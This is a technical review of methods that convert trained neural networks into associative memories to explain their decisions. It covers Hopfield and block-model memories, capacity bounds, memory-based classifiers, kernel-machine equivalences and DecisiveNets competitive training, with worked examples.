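# Converting trained neural networks into associative memories to explain their decisions

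## Associative memories and what it means to convert a network into one

An associative memory returns a stored item when given part of that item or a cue linked to it. In ordinary computer memory, a program requests an address, such as slot 4,017, and gets whatever is stored there. An associative memory has no addresses and uses the content of the cue to find the item. Yao, Gripon and Rabbat (2013), in *A Massively Parallel Associative Memory Based on Sparse Neural Networks*, list database engines, network routers and face recognition among the uses. Researchers built such memories out of artificial neurons decades before deep learning. In the simplest of them, unlike in modern networks, a person can follow a retrieval link by link and find out why a given answer came back.

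That property is the reason to try converting a trained deep network into an associative memory. A network that classifies images or continues a text has learned many associations, but it holds them in a form that people can't read directly. A conversion is any procedure that rewrites, retrains or replaces part of the network so that it works by storing and retrieving associations.

### A network layer and why its output is hard to explain

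Deep networks consist of layers, and a typical layer computes y = σ(Wx + b). Here x is the list of incoming activations (the numbers that units output for a given input), W is a table of weights with one row per output unit, b is a list of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b in small steps until the last layer's outputs match the desired answers on the training data.

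All of this is elementary arithmetic that anyone with the weights can repeat, but there is a lot of it. Gripon, Lassance and Hacene (2020), in *DecisiveNets*, name the very large number of trainable parameters as a main reason why decisions are hard to explain, and one standard image classifier in their experiments needs about 1.3 billion multiplications for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The arithmetic is also dense. Most inputs contribute a little to most outputs, and the next layer mixes the results again, so a single weight has no meaning apart from the thousands around it.

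Superposition makes individual units even harder to interpret. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has units, so one unit can take part in many unrelated features. Suppose two units represent three features, each with a direction in the plane 120 degrees from the other two. When one feature is present with strength 1, measuring the activations along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the other directions gives −1/2, which a ReLU sets to zero. Two units can therefore represent three features without error if only one is present at a time. If two are present, each measures 1/2 instead of 1. But if the first feature points along the first unit's axis, that unit is nonzero for all three features, so its activation alone is weak evidence of which one is present. In a real layer, nobody knows the features or their directions in advance. Forcing most units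 to be silent leaves less room for features to share units, but it does not guarantee that each remaining unit represents only one feature.

### From Hopfield to the block model

The best-known neural associative memory is the network that John Hopfield described in 1982. Its units take the values −1 and +1, and it associates each pattern with itself so that it can recover the whole pattern from a damaged copy. The weights are W = Σ x xᵀ over all stored patterns x, with the diagonal set to zero. Retrieval starts with the damaged copy as the state s and repeatedly replaces s with the sign of Ws until s stops changing. It is hard to say what any one weight is for, because each is a sum over all the stored patterns.

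David Willshaw and colleagues had proposed a design that is easier to interpret in 1969. Each unit is 0 or 1, each pattern has few ones, and each weight records only whether two units were ever active together in a stored item. The design can also link a cue to a different kind of answer, such as an image code to a label, which makes it a hetero-associative memory.

*Sparse neural networks with large learning diversity* (Gripon and Berrou, 2011) divides the units into c blocks of ℓ units each and adds the constraint that a valid pattern has exactly one active unit in every block. A five-letter word, for example, can be represented with five blocks, one per letter position, each containing 26 units. Storing the word links its five active units to one another. The original model associates each word with itself, and its characteristic fault is that it can accept words that were never stored.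 After storing "brain", "grade" and "gamin", the network also accepts "grain", because those three words together have created all the links among the units for "grain".

For pairs of different patterns, Gripon and colleagues write the storage rule of the block model in *DecisiveNets* as

W = max over stored pairs (x, y) of y xᵀ,

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. An entry of W is 1 if some stored pair had that input unit and that output unit both active, and 0 otherwise. Retrieval computes z = Wx, which counts for each output unit how many active input units link to it. Then each output block applies winner-takes-all: the unit with the highest count outputs 1 and the others output 0. If two units tie for the highest count, both output 1.

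The order of storage makes no difference, and storing a new pair never removes an old link. When a stored cue is presented in full, the correct unit in each output block therefore receives the highest possible count, c, though other units can tie with it.

The whole procedure still has the form σ(Wx + b), where the weights are zeros and ones, b is zero, and σ is the block-wise winner-takes-all. A memory of this type is an unusually restricted neural network layer, which is why it makes sense to try converting a network into such a memory.

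### A small memory, link by link

Suppose that inputs have two blocks of three units and outputs have two blocks of two. Write (2,1) for a pattern whose active units are the second in the first block and the first in the second block. Store three pairs:

1. (1,1) → (1,1)
2. (2,2) → (2,1)
3. (3,1) → (1,2)

The input units are A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and the output units are P1, P2, Q1 and Q2. Storing the first pair creates four links, from A1 and B1 to P1 and Q1. The second pair creates another four, and the third creates only three because the link from B1 to P1 already exists, so 11 of the 24 possible links are now on. The cue (3,1) activates A3 and B1. P1 has two links from these units and P2 has none, while Q1 has one, from B1, and Q2 has two. The answer is therefore (1,2), which is correct. The same count gives the right answer for the other two cues.

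Storing a fourth pair, (1,2) → (2,2), adds three links. The table lists the pairs that produce each link, but the memory itself keeps only a 1 wherever the table has an entry.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | | 3 | 1, 3 | | |
| P2 | 4 | 2 | | | 2, 4 | |
| Q1 | 1 | 2 | | 1 | 2 | |
| Q2 | 4 | | 3 | 3 | 4 | |

The first output block is still correct for all four cues. In the second, the cue (1,1) now produces a tie between Q1 and Q2, with two links each. The wrong unit, Q2, gets its links from A1, written by pair 4, and from B1, written by pair 3. Neither pair has the cue (1,1), but each shares one unit with it. The cue (1,2) ties for the same kind of reason, because Q1 gets a link from A1 through pair 1 and another from B2 through pair 2. Anyone can trace every such error to particular links and, with the list of pairs, to the items that collided.

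Counting how often each link was written would not break the two ties, because every link in them was written exactly once. Real-valued weights would break them. All four pairs come out correctly if Q1 has no weights and Q2 has weights of 0, −2 and 2 from A1, A2 and A3, and −1 and 1 from B1 and B2. A trained layer can learn weights like these, but the memory cannot represent them because its links are only on or off. We should expect some loss of this kind from any conversion that goes all the way to explicit links.

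When one memory feeds another, a tie in one layer also disturbs the next, because both winners send signals onward and their block is counted twice. Yao and colleagues describe cases in which this makes a wrong unit win outright. They favour an alternative rule, in which each input block adds at most one to any unit's count.

### How many patterns fit

Capacity results depend on how capacity is defined. Most concern memories that associate each pattern with itself, and their criterion is stability, meaning that applying the retrieval rule once to a stored pattern returns the same pattern. Below, N is the number of units, M is the number of stored patterns, and log is the natural logarithm.

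A Hopfield network of N units can store at most M = N/(2 log N) random patterns if it is to recall them without errors. Each unit receives a signal of about N from the right pattern and random interference of typical size √(MN) from the others, so it flips with probability of roughly exp(−N/2M). The expected number of flips, N·exp(−N/2M), must go to zero as N grows, which gives the limit.

Networks can store far more patterns when the patterns are sparse. Papers on the block model give different formulas for this capacity. *DecisiveNets* gives n²/log n for n units, while *Structured Clique Networks as Efficient Associative Memories* (Gripon, 2021) gives d²/log² d for a Willshaw network of d units retrieving from partly erased cues. The theorem behind both formulas is in *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2015), and it has the squared logarithm.

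The result assumes that the patterns are random and independent and that the number of units, N, goes to infinity. Each unit is active with probability (log N)/N, so a pattern has about log N active units. Retrieval takes one step and keeps the units with the highest count. If the network stores M = α N²/(log N)² patterns, a given stored pattern is stable with probability tending to 1 when α is below −log(1 − 1/e), about 0.46, and fails with probability tending to 1 when α is above that value.

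The threshold comes from counting false links. After M patterns, a given link is on with probability close to 1 − e^(−α). A silent unit lights up wrongly only if all of the roughly log N active units link to it, which has probability (1 − e^(−α))^(log N). The expected number of these errors across N units tends to zero exactly when α is below the threshold. If the cue has lost a fraction ρ of its ones, fewer links must be on by chance to cause an error, and the limit on α drops to −log(1 − e^(−1/(1−ρ))). Losing half the ones lowers this limit from 0.46 to about 0.15.

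Taken at face value, the formulas give a capacity of about 130 patterns for a Hopfield network with 2,048 units and 33,000 for a Willshaw network of the same size. This somewhat overstates the sparse Willshaw model's advantage, because a pattern with eight ones among 2,048 units carries only about 73 bits, compared with 2,048 for a Hopfield pattern.

The block model reaches the same order, N²/(log N)², when it has c blocks of ℓ units and c is about log ℓ. The theorem in the comparative study gives M = αℓ²/c², which is smaller than the order stated in its introduction by a factor of c². The proof relies on the remark that the block model is almost a Willshaw model, and applying the Willshaw bound gives N²/c², which equals ℓ². So ℓ²/c² is probably a mistake, though the 2021 slides repeat it. Gripon and colleagues prove the matching upper limit only for the Willshaw model, because units within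 a block are not independent. In their simulations with 2,048 units and half of each cue missing, the block model made the fewest errors, followed by the Willshaw model, and a variant that counts repeated links made the most.

Gripon and Berrou stored 15,000 random messages of 64 bits in a network of eight blocks of 256 units each. They erased half the blocks of each cue and recovered all but about 2 percent of the messages after four rounds of retrieval. A Hopfield network using the same amount of memory held 60 messages of 790 bits, with 9 percent errors. Gripon and Berrou's network therefore held 250 times as many messages but, since they were shorter, 20 times as much information. The repeated rounds matter because the formula for a single round predicts failure for about 83 percent of the same half-erased cues.

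A layer in a deep network normally gets only one round of retrieval, but its input is complete. The same counting covers this case. If cues and answers each have eight blocks of 256 units, storing 15,000 random pairs turns on about 20 percent of the links. A wrong output unit ties with the correct one only if all eight active input units link to it, which has a probability of about three in a million. With 2,040 wrong units, a tie occurs somewhere in roughly 0.6 percent of retrievals. *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory* (Sacouto and Wichert, 2023) summarizes a similar estimate for cue-answer pairs in the unblocked Willshaw memory. With m active units in each pattern, it gives M = (log 2)·N²/m², again for random patterns and assuming independence.

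Larger capacities are possible if a link can join more than two units. Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, prove that Willshaw memories with links among n units can hold on the order of N^n/(log N)^n patterns. They prove this for the stability of one given pattern, and do not claim that all stored patterns are stable at once or that damaged cues can be repaired. Their block model has many small blocks instead of a few large ones, so its figures do not compare directly with the earlier ones. Links among more units also make it harder for a person to inspect the memory for an explanation, because 2,048 units have about 2 million possible pairs but 1.4 billion possible triples.

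### Why real data needs recoding first

All these figures depend on patterns being sparse and on every unit being active about equally often. Raw data meets neither condition. Sacouto and Wichert treated each pixel as a unit in two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and found that the units fire often and at very different rates.

Uneven use is the more damaging of the two faults. Suppose one input unit is active in half of all stored pairs, while each output unit is active in one pair out of 256. After 15,000 pairs, that input unit will almost certainly have a link to every output unit, so it adds one to every count and doesn't help distinguish between the outputs. Boguslawski, Gripon and colleagues (2013), in *Storing non-uniformly distributed messages in networks of neural cliques*, measured the effect on the block model. With 15,000 evenly distributed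 messages and half of each cue erased, retrieval failed 2.9 percent of the time. The failure rate reached 4.7 percent with only 2,000 messages when they were drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

Their remedies spread frequent values over more units. Appending two random bits to every value, which enlarges each block from 256 to 1,024 units, brings performance close to that for evenly distributed data. Recoding with a compression code, which gives frequent values short codewords and fills the freed space with random bits, works better still. These remedies are fine for a database but less attractive for explanation, because the added bits are arbitrary. A link to a unit that stands for "this value, with random suffix 01" explains no more than a link to the value would.

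Sacouto and Wichert learn the code instead. Their encoder has groups of units, and each group receives a randomly placed patch of the image. Every unit in a group has a prototype, and the unit whose prototype is nearest to the patch becomes active, with a penalty for units that have been active too often. The output has one active unit per group, so it is a block pattern in the sense of Gripon and Berrou. The penalty evens out the firing rates, and using many groups means that similar images share some of their active units, which would be impossible with a single group. On the digits, the firing rates are close to those of ideal random codes, and closer than those of the deep autoencoders (networks trained to compress and reconstruct their input) used for comparison.

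The layers of a deep network already recode images or text, but their codes need not be sparse or even. These inner layers make conversion difficult because a memory needs pairs of patterns to store, and training data supplies only inputs and final answers, not the correct patterns for the layers in between. The main approaches differ in how they obtain these inner codes. For example, *DecisiveNets* makes a network's units compete during training, while another approach reads the existing weights of a language model as keys and values.

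### Three questions to ask of a conversion

The first is whether the activations are sparse. A person can name the units behind a decision if only a handful are active for each input. If hundreds contribute, an explanation has to leave most of them out, and the choice of which to omit needs its own evidence.

Associative memories also differ in whether each stored item can be listed. The pairs in the small memory above can't be listed unless someone keeps a separate record of them. Storing (1,1) → (1,2) as a fifth pair would add no link, so the matrix is the same whether or not that pair was ever stored. "Grain" is another form of the same problem. Training examples kept in a file can easily be listed, even if their codes are dense and unreadable.

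The last question is whether the weights are explicit links, each present or absent for a reason that can be stated. A network with very sparse activations can still connect its units through millions of real-valued weights. Knowing which units were active then gives no short explanation of why those units won.

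## Replacing the final classifier with a memory of training examples

The last layer of a network is easier to convert than the inner ones because every training example provides an output from the layer below and a label to store with it. The least invasive conversion therefore replaces only the last layer and keeps the rest of the trained network as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A memory that links feature vectors to labels then classifies the image.

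### A sparse memory on top of an image classifier

In *Transfer Learning with Sparse Associative Memories*, Jodelet, Gripon and Hagiwara (2019) replaced the final classifier of VGG-16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with a memory of training examples. Removing the classification layer left a feature vector of 4,096 real numbers. A block memory needs exactly one active unit per block, so they had to recode the vector first.

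Jodelet and colleagues' main model cuts the vector into 128 pieces of 32 numbers each. Each piece goes to its own self-organizing map, a grid of 100 units, each with a prototype of 32 numbers. The unit whose prototype is nearest to the piece outputs 1, and the other 99 output 0. They train each map on ImageNet features, moving the nearest prototype and those of nearby units on the grid towards each feature. The resulting code for an image has 12,800 units, 128 of which are active.

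The memory stores these codes using the block model's rule, which links each training image's 128 active units to its label. To classify a new dog picture, the memory scores each breed by counting the maps whose winning unit also won for at least one training picture of that breed. It then picks the breed with the highest score.

Jodelet and colleagues tested the model on five collections with many similar classes and compared it with ordinary classifiers given the same VGG-16 features. The table shows the percentage of test images for which the top answer was right. For the three-layer network, it shows the version trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which was the best of three variants on every collection. A support vector machine (SVM) fits boundaries between classes, and k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) compares the new feature vector with all the stored ones.

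| Collection | Classes | Training images | Three-layer network | SVM | k-NN | Sparse memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 102 | 2,040 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 57.1 | 66.9 |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 5,360 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Birds | 200 | 3,000 | 37.3 | 38.0 | 24.7 | 41.5 |
| Dogs | 120 | 12,000 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Human actions | 40 | 4,000 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 59.1 |

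On four of the five collections, the memory is 4 to 11 points less accurate than the best classifier, which seems too large a loss to call slight, as Jodelet and colleagues do. When any of the top five answers may be right, the memory is never more than 5 points behind. It also beats k-NN everywhere, even though k-NN keeps the full feature vectors. The dog scores are probably inflated for all the methods, since those pictures come from ImageNet.

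The memory's main advantage is that it can learn new classes with little computation, because adding a class writes a new row of links and leaves the old rows unchanged. When Jodelet and colleagues taught the 120 dog breeds one after another, the memory ended with the same 71.9 percent accuracy as before, while the three-layer network fell to 0.66 percent because it always predicted the last breed it had learned. Retraining that network from scratch to add the last breed took about 2,700 times as long as adding it to the memory.

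On/off links become a problem when classes are large. If the 100 training pictures of a breed landed at random on a map's 100 units, they would turn on about 63 percent of the breed's links in that map. With 1,300 pictures, roughly the number per class in ImageNet, they would turn on nearly all of them, and every class would get almost the same score. Real pictures of one class cluster, so the true figures are lower, but the experimental results fit this explanation. A version that counts how often each link was written did better than the on/off version on ImageNet and worse on the dogs.

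The memory explains a decision through a count that anyone can check, using the 128 active units and a list of the classes linked to each. Jodelet and colleagues never test whether such a list helps a person. It may not, because each prototype describes 32 arbitrary entries of a feature vector, which need not correspond to anything visible in the picture. The memory also can't be used to identify the training examples behind a decision. As with "grain", a breed can score high because 100 different pictures each matched in one map, even if no single picture resembles the new one.

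### Explaining a decision by the examples it retrieves

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) keeps the training examples themselves. The method runs every training image through the trained network once and saves the output of each layer. For a new image, it finds the 75 training images at each layer whose saved outputs are most similar to the new image's output. It measures similarity with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For each candidate label, it then counts how many of these neighbours, over all layers, have a different label.

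Suppose the network has four layers, so there are 300 neighbours, and 290 of them are sevens. The label 7 then gets a count of 10, because 10 neighbours have a different label. Papernot and McDaniel compute the same count for the correct label of each of about 750 held-out images. If 600 of those counts are 10 or higher, the label 7 gets a score of 600/750, or 0.8. The label with the highest score becomes the prediction, and Papernot and McDaniel call its score the credibility of the prediction.

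This procedure barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2 to 99.1 percent on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 90.6 to 90.9 on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and from 93.4 to 93.6 on traffic signs. These figures don't measure fidelity, which is how often the two classifiers agree on individual images.

Low credibility can also warn that a prediction is unreliable. When Papernot and McDaniel gave pictures of letters to the digit classifier, credibility averaged 6 percent, while the network's own top probability averaged 33 percent. They also looked for test images where a confident prediction disagreed with the label, and found some that were mislabeled in the original collection.

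There is much less evidence that the neighbours explain decisions. Papernot and McDaniel took a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known ImageNet classifier labels "basketball", and looked up its ten nearest training images at the last hidden layer. These showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed white tennis players on grass. Papernot and McDaniel conjecture that the ball contributed to the first prediction, perhaps alongside skin colour.

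I would put more weight on the crop than on the neighbours here.

The ten images all came from the class the network had already predicted, so they would have shown basketball players whatever the reason for the prediction. Cropping out the ball changed the network's answer, but the crop also removed some of the background.

*Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) makes the retrieved examples part of the computation. The model draws 100 random training images as its memory, and the feature extractor encodes them along with the new image. The sparsemax function turns the cosine similarities between the new image and the memory images into weights that add up to 1, setting the small ones to exactly zero. For instance, similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become weights of 0.55, 0.45 and 0. The final layers receive the weighted sum of the memory encodings along with the encoding of the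 new image. This is a larger intervention than the other two, because the feature extractor trains together with the memory.

Memory Wrap helps most when data are scarce. With 5,000 training images and the small network MobileNet-v2, it raised accuracy from 85.5 to 88.7 percent on SVHN and from 72.8 to 75.3 percent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the full datasets, La Rosa and colleagues report comparable accuracy in most cases.

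The explanations were tested by feeding the model the stored image with the highest weight as a new input, with a fresh memory, and checking whether it got the same class as the original image. It did in 94.6 percent of cases on SVHN and 88.5 percent on CIFAR-10. But two images with similar encodings will usually get the same class even if the final layers ignore the memory, so this is weak evidence that the stored image influenced the decision. Deleting the stored image and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test. In a variant of the model, the final layers receive only the memory's output, so they can't ignore it. This variant was about as accurate in these two settings.

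When the top stored image had a different predicted class from the new image, the model was right only 49.0 percent of the time on SVHN and 45.8 percent on CIFAR-10, so a mismatch is a good reason to distrust the model's prediction.

### The exact memory inside a linear layer

These methods all add a memory to the network. Another approach uses the memory that gradient descent already builds. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) applies a result from the 1960s to the layers of modern networks.

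Suppose that a linear layer computes y = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, meaning the direction in which a change of output would increase the error fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is g xᵀ. A gradient descent step of size η therefore adds −ηg xᵀ to W. Writing e for −ηg, the weights after T training inputs are

W = W₀ + Σ eₜ xₜᵀ,

and the output for a new input x is

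Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ (xₜ · x).

The second formula describes a memory with T stored pairs. Each key is an input that the layer received during training, and its value is the scaled error signal from that moment. The layer takes the dot product of the new input with every key and adds up the values, weighted by these dot products. The storage rule resembles that of the block model, but it uses a sum instead of the maximum and real numbers instead of zeros and ones.

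For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and one output starts from W₀ = 0 and is trained with a step size of 0.5. The error is the output minus the target. The first training input is (1,0) with target 2. The output is 0, so the error is −2, the stored value is +1 and the weights become (1,0). The second input is (1,1) with target 0. The output is now 1, so the error is 1, the stored value is −0.5 and the weights become (0.5, −0.5).

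For the test input (1,2), the dot product with the first key is 1, which contributes +1. The dot product with the second key is 3, which contributes −1.5. The total is −0.5, which matches the result from the trained weights, 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

The memory divides up the result of one training run but can't be used to predict the result of another, because the stored errors depend on everything the network learned earlier. Without the first example, the output for (1,1) would have been 0, which is its target, so training would have changed nothing and the test output would be 0. Deleting the first pair from the memory gives −1.5 instead, so the +1 is not the effect of having trained on the first example.

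The memory is also much larger than the weights it replaces. Training for 300 epochs (passes through the data) on 50,000 images stores 15 million pairs per layer. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, that is about 15 billion numbers in place of 262,144 weights. Every pair whose key is not at right angles to the new input contributes to the output, so the exact explanation of one output can have millions of terms.

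Irie and colleagues recorded a complete training run for a small network on MNIST, which gave 384,000 keys for each of its three linear layers. For a correctly classified 6, some of the strongest matches were images of 0. Summing the dot products by class showed a clearer pattern. In the output layer, the class with the largest sum matched the network's answer for 84.7 percent of correctly classified test images, but only 60.1 percent of misclassified ones. These sums leave out the stored values, which determine whether a match pushes the output up or down, so they only summarize the keys and are not exact, as the formula is.

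The same group also trained a network on MNIST and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97 to 45 percent. The memory still held all the digit pairs, but the clothing pairs also contributed to the same outputs. In one case, the network classified a handwritten 1 as class 3 because it also matched many pictures of dresses, which were labeled 3. Jodelet and colleagues avoid this interference by giving each class its own row of links.

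None of this works on a trained model without a record of its training. Many different sets of pairs add up to the same weights, so we can't work out from the weights alone which pairs produced them.

### Domingos's claim about whole networks

The formula for a linear layer is a simple kernel machine, a model of the form f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ). The kernel K measures the similarity between the new input x and each training input xᵢ, and for a linear layer it is the dot product. The weights aᵢ and the constant b are fixed. Domingos (2020) extends the idea to networks of any depth in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*.

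His argument follows the output for a new input x while training changes the weights in infinitesimally small steps. At each moment, the output changes at the rate

dy/dt = −Σ L′ᵢ (∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)),

where L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss for training example i and ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to all the network's weights. Two inputs count as similar if the same change of weights would move both outputs in the same direction. Adding up this similarity over the whole of training gives what Domingos calls the path kernel. The final output is then the output of the untrained network plus a sum over training examples, each with its path kernel multiplied by an average of −L′ᵢ. He concludes that deep networks essentially memorize their training data and match new inputs against it, and he doubts that they discover new representations.

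The main problem is that the weights aᵢ differ for every new input, because the average of L′ᵢ is weighted by similarity to x. Domingos concedes this in a remark after the proof. If the weights may depend on x, any function f can be written in this form by setting a₁(x) = f(x)/K(x, x₁), wherever K is not zero, and all the other weights to zero. The theorem must therefore be informative only in what it says about how the weights arise during training. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find the dependence on x difficult to interpret and prefer to leave the sum over time as it is. They make the more modest claim that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment.

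Real training also takes finite steps. Courtois and colleagues prove a version of the result for this case, with an error on the order of the sum of the squared step sizes. For 10,000 steps of size 0.1, that sum is 100, so the bound guarantees little unless the steps are very small. They found that the kernel helped them understand networks on simple problems but was of limited help with a network trained to judge whether planar shapes are connected.

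Domingos's conclusion about representations doesn't follow either. The gradients in the path kernel depend on the weights at each moment, and training changes those weights. The measure of similarity is therefore partly learned from the data.

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes the error that comes from finite training steps. Each step moves the weights along a straight line. The method computes the training examples' gradients at the start of that line, because those gradients determined the step, and averages the new input's gradient along the line.

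A model with one weight shows the difference between using the gradient at the start of a step and using the average gradient along it. Let f(x) = w²x with w = 1. The training example is x = 1 with target 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. The gradient of the loss is 2, so the step lowers w to 0.8. For x = 3, the output falls from 3 to 1.92, a change of −1.08. The gradient of this output is 6 at the start of the step, which gives a predicted change of −0.1 × 2 × 6 = −1.2. Its average along the step is 5.4, which gives −1.08 exactly.

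Adding up the steps gives one kernel machine per step, with weights that no longer depend on the new input. To merge them into a single kernel machine, Bell and colleagues need the loss derivative to stay constant throughout training. For classifiers, they do this by treating the log-probabilities as the network's output. The usual loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that log-probability is always −1. They also need the untrained network to give the same output for every input, so they start with the last layer's weights set to zero. For other losses, it is still unknown when the machines can be merged.

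Bell and colleagues computed the kernel for small image classifiers. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis that restates the result, calls the method practical, but it is hard to call it practical for larger networks. With 10 million weights and 15 million visits to training images, the calculation needs at least 150 trillion gradient entries. Grouping the result by image would still leave 50,000 contributions to each decision, and the theorem does not guarantee that most of them are small.

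## Training a network's units to compete until it works like a memory

The kernel formulas apply to every layer of a network, but they attribute each decision to thousands of training examples. In *DecisiveNets*, Gripon and colleagues change how the inner layers compute. They group a layer's units into blocks and make the units in each block compete during training, until only the winner passes on its output. The layer then produces a code with one active unit per block, the kind of pattern that Gripon and Berrou's block memory stores. Training determines which unit wins for which input, so nobody has to supply the correct codes for the inner layers.

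### Earlier networks with local competition

In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues had already trained networks whose units compete in pairs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In each pair, the unit with the larger sum passes it on unchanged, and the other outputs zero. The error signal travels back only through the winning units, so each training example adjusts only the part of the network that it activated.

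A ReLU also silences units, but it compares each sum with zero instead of with a neighbour. If two units have sums of 3 and 2, two ReLUs pass on both, while a competing pair passes on only the 3. If the sums are −1 and −3, the ReLUs pass on neither, while the pair passes on the −1. Averaged over all possible combinations of signs, both designs pass on half of the sums, so competition in pairs makes the number of active units constant without making it much smaller.

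The competing network misclassified 1.28 percent of handwritten digits when the pixels were treated as an unordered list. A ReLU network misclassified 1.43 percent, or 1.30 percent with dropout, which turns off random units during training. Other networks that also applied dropout to the input had error rates as low as 0.94 percent. On this easy task, the competing network was about as accurate as the standard methods of the time.

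Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether competition protects what a network has already learned. They trained each network on the digits 0 to 4 and then, with a new output layer, on 5 to 9. They then restored the old output layer and retested the first five digits. The competing network's error rose from 1.55 to 6.12 percent, while the ReLU network's rose from 1.30 to 16.63 percent. These are averages over ten starting points, and the results varied a lot between runs. A reviewer called this experiment "not quite correct" in a review published by NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, and Srivastava and colleagues note that the error values depend on the learning rate. Even if the results are taken at face value, the protection is only partial, whereas the class-by-class memory of Jodelet and colleagues lost nothing when it learned new classes.

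The winning units were also related to the class. For each digit, Srivastava and colleagues listed the units that were active for at least 90 percent of its images. The lists for 3 and 8 shared more units than those for 1 and 2, and the lists overlapped less after training.

### Raising the competition during training

*DecisiveNets* applies competition to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid with one activation per position. Gripon and colleagues divide a layer's feature maps into blocks of ℓ, and the ℓ activations in a block compete at each position. When ℓ = 1, there is no competition.

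Srivastava and colleagues applied winner-takes-all from the first training step, but *DecisiveNets* starts with mild competition and strengthens it. Each activation x gets a softmax weight, which is exp(tx) divided by the sum of the same expression over the block. The number t sets the strength of the competition. The method multiplies each activation by its own weight divided by the largest weight in the block. The sums cancel, which leaves

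yᵢ = xᵢ · exp(−t(m − xᵢ)),

where m is the largest activation in the block. The winner has xᵢ = m, so it keeps its full value whatever t is. A loser shrinks by a factor that depends on how far behind it is.

In a block with activations of 2.0 and 1.5, the winner outputs 2.0 at every value of t. The table shows the loser's output as t rises, and how strongly that output responds to a small change in the loser's own activation. The last column shows what the loser's output would be if its activation were 1.95 instead of 1.5.

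| t | Output of a loser at 1.5 | Response to a small change | Output of a loser at 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.18 |

At t = 0, the formula changes nothing. At t = 1, the loser has lost more than a third of its output, but that output responds more strongly to changes in its activation than before, because raising the activation also narrows the gap to the winner. Gradient descent can still turn the loser into the winner. By t = 10, the response is weak, and it is harder to change which unit wins for this input.

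Gripon and colleagues then switch to hard winner-takes-all, which sets every loser to zero. This removes a negligible output of 0.01 for the first pair but 1.18 for the closer pair, so the switch can still disturb a network with many near-ties.

The strength of the competition depends on t multiplied by the gap between activations, so doubling every activation in a block has the same effect as doubling t. A value of t that suits one layer may therefore make the competition too weak or too strong in another.

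The timing of the rise in t may matter too. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) recorded which units were active for each training image after every pass through the data. In the first few passes, units switched on or off for up to 20 percent of the images on average, but this soon fell below 5 percent. If the winners in *DecisiveNets* settle as quickly, much of the rise in t comes after most of them are fixed.

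### Accuracy at different block sizes

Gripon and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of five runs. They also trained the 50-layer ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, but ran each setting only once. The table's middle column gives the largest share of activations that can be non-zero where units compete.

| Block size ℓ | Largest active share | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
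|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95.21% | 78.50% |
| 2 | 50% | 95.25% | 79.23% |
| 4 | 25% | 94.65% | 76.58% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 92.95% | 70.46% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 78.28% | 53.05% |

Competition in blocks of two didn't measurably reduce accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.04 percentage points on CIFAR-10, or four of the 10,000 test images. It rose by 0.73 points on CIFAR-100, but a single run can't show whether competition caused that gain or whether a different random start would have reversed it.

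The losses from larger blocks are too big to dismiss in the same way. At ℓ = 4 the network makes about 12 percent more errors on CIFAR-10 than without competition. At ℓ = 8 it makes 47 percent more, and at ℓ = 64 four and a half times as many. On CIFAR-100, accuracy drops at smaller block sizes, with a loss of 8 points at ℓ = 8 compared with 2.3 points on CIFAR-10. That could be because telling 100 classes apart requires more information from each layer, but the two experiments also use different networks.

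Accuracy at ℓ = 4 also depends on how t changes during training. On CIFAR-100, it ranges from 53.00 to 76.89 percent across the settings tested at this block size, although Gripon and colleagues describe it as having very little dependence on them. The worst setting does as badly as blocks of 64 in the main experiment. Anyone who applies the method to a new network should expect to search for a schedule, which adds to the work of conversion.

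None of these figures measure fidelity, because Gripon and colleagues train each network with competition from the start, so there is no original network whose decisions it must reproduce. Two networks with accuracies of 95.21 and 95.25 percent could disagree on as many as 9.5 percent of the test images if they misclassified different images. Explaining the competing network's decisions therefore does not explain the ordinary network's, even where their accuracies match.

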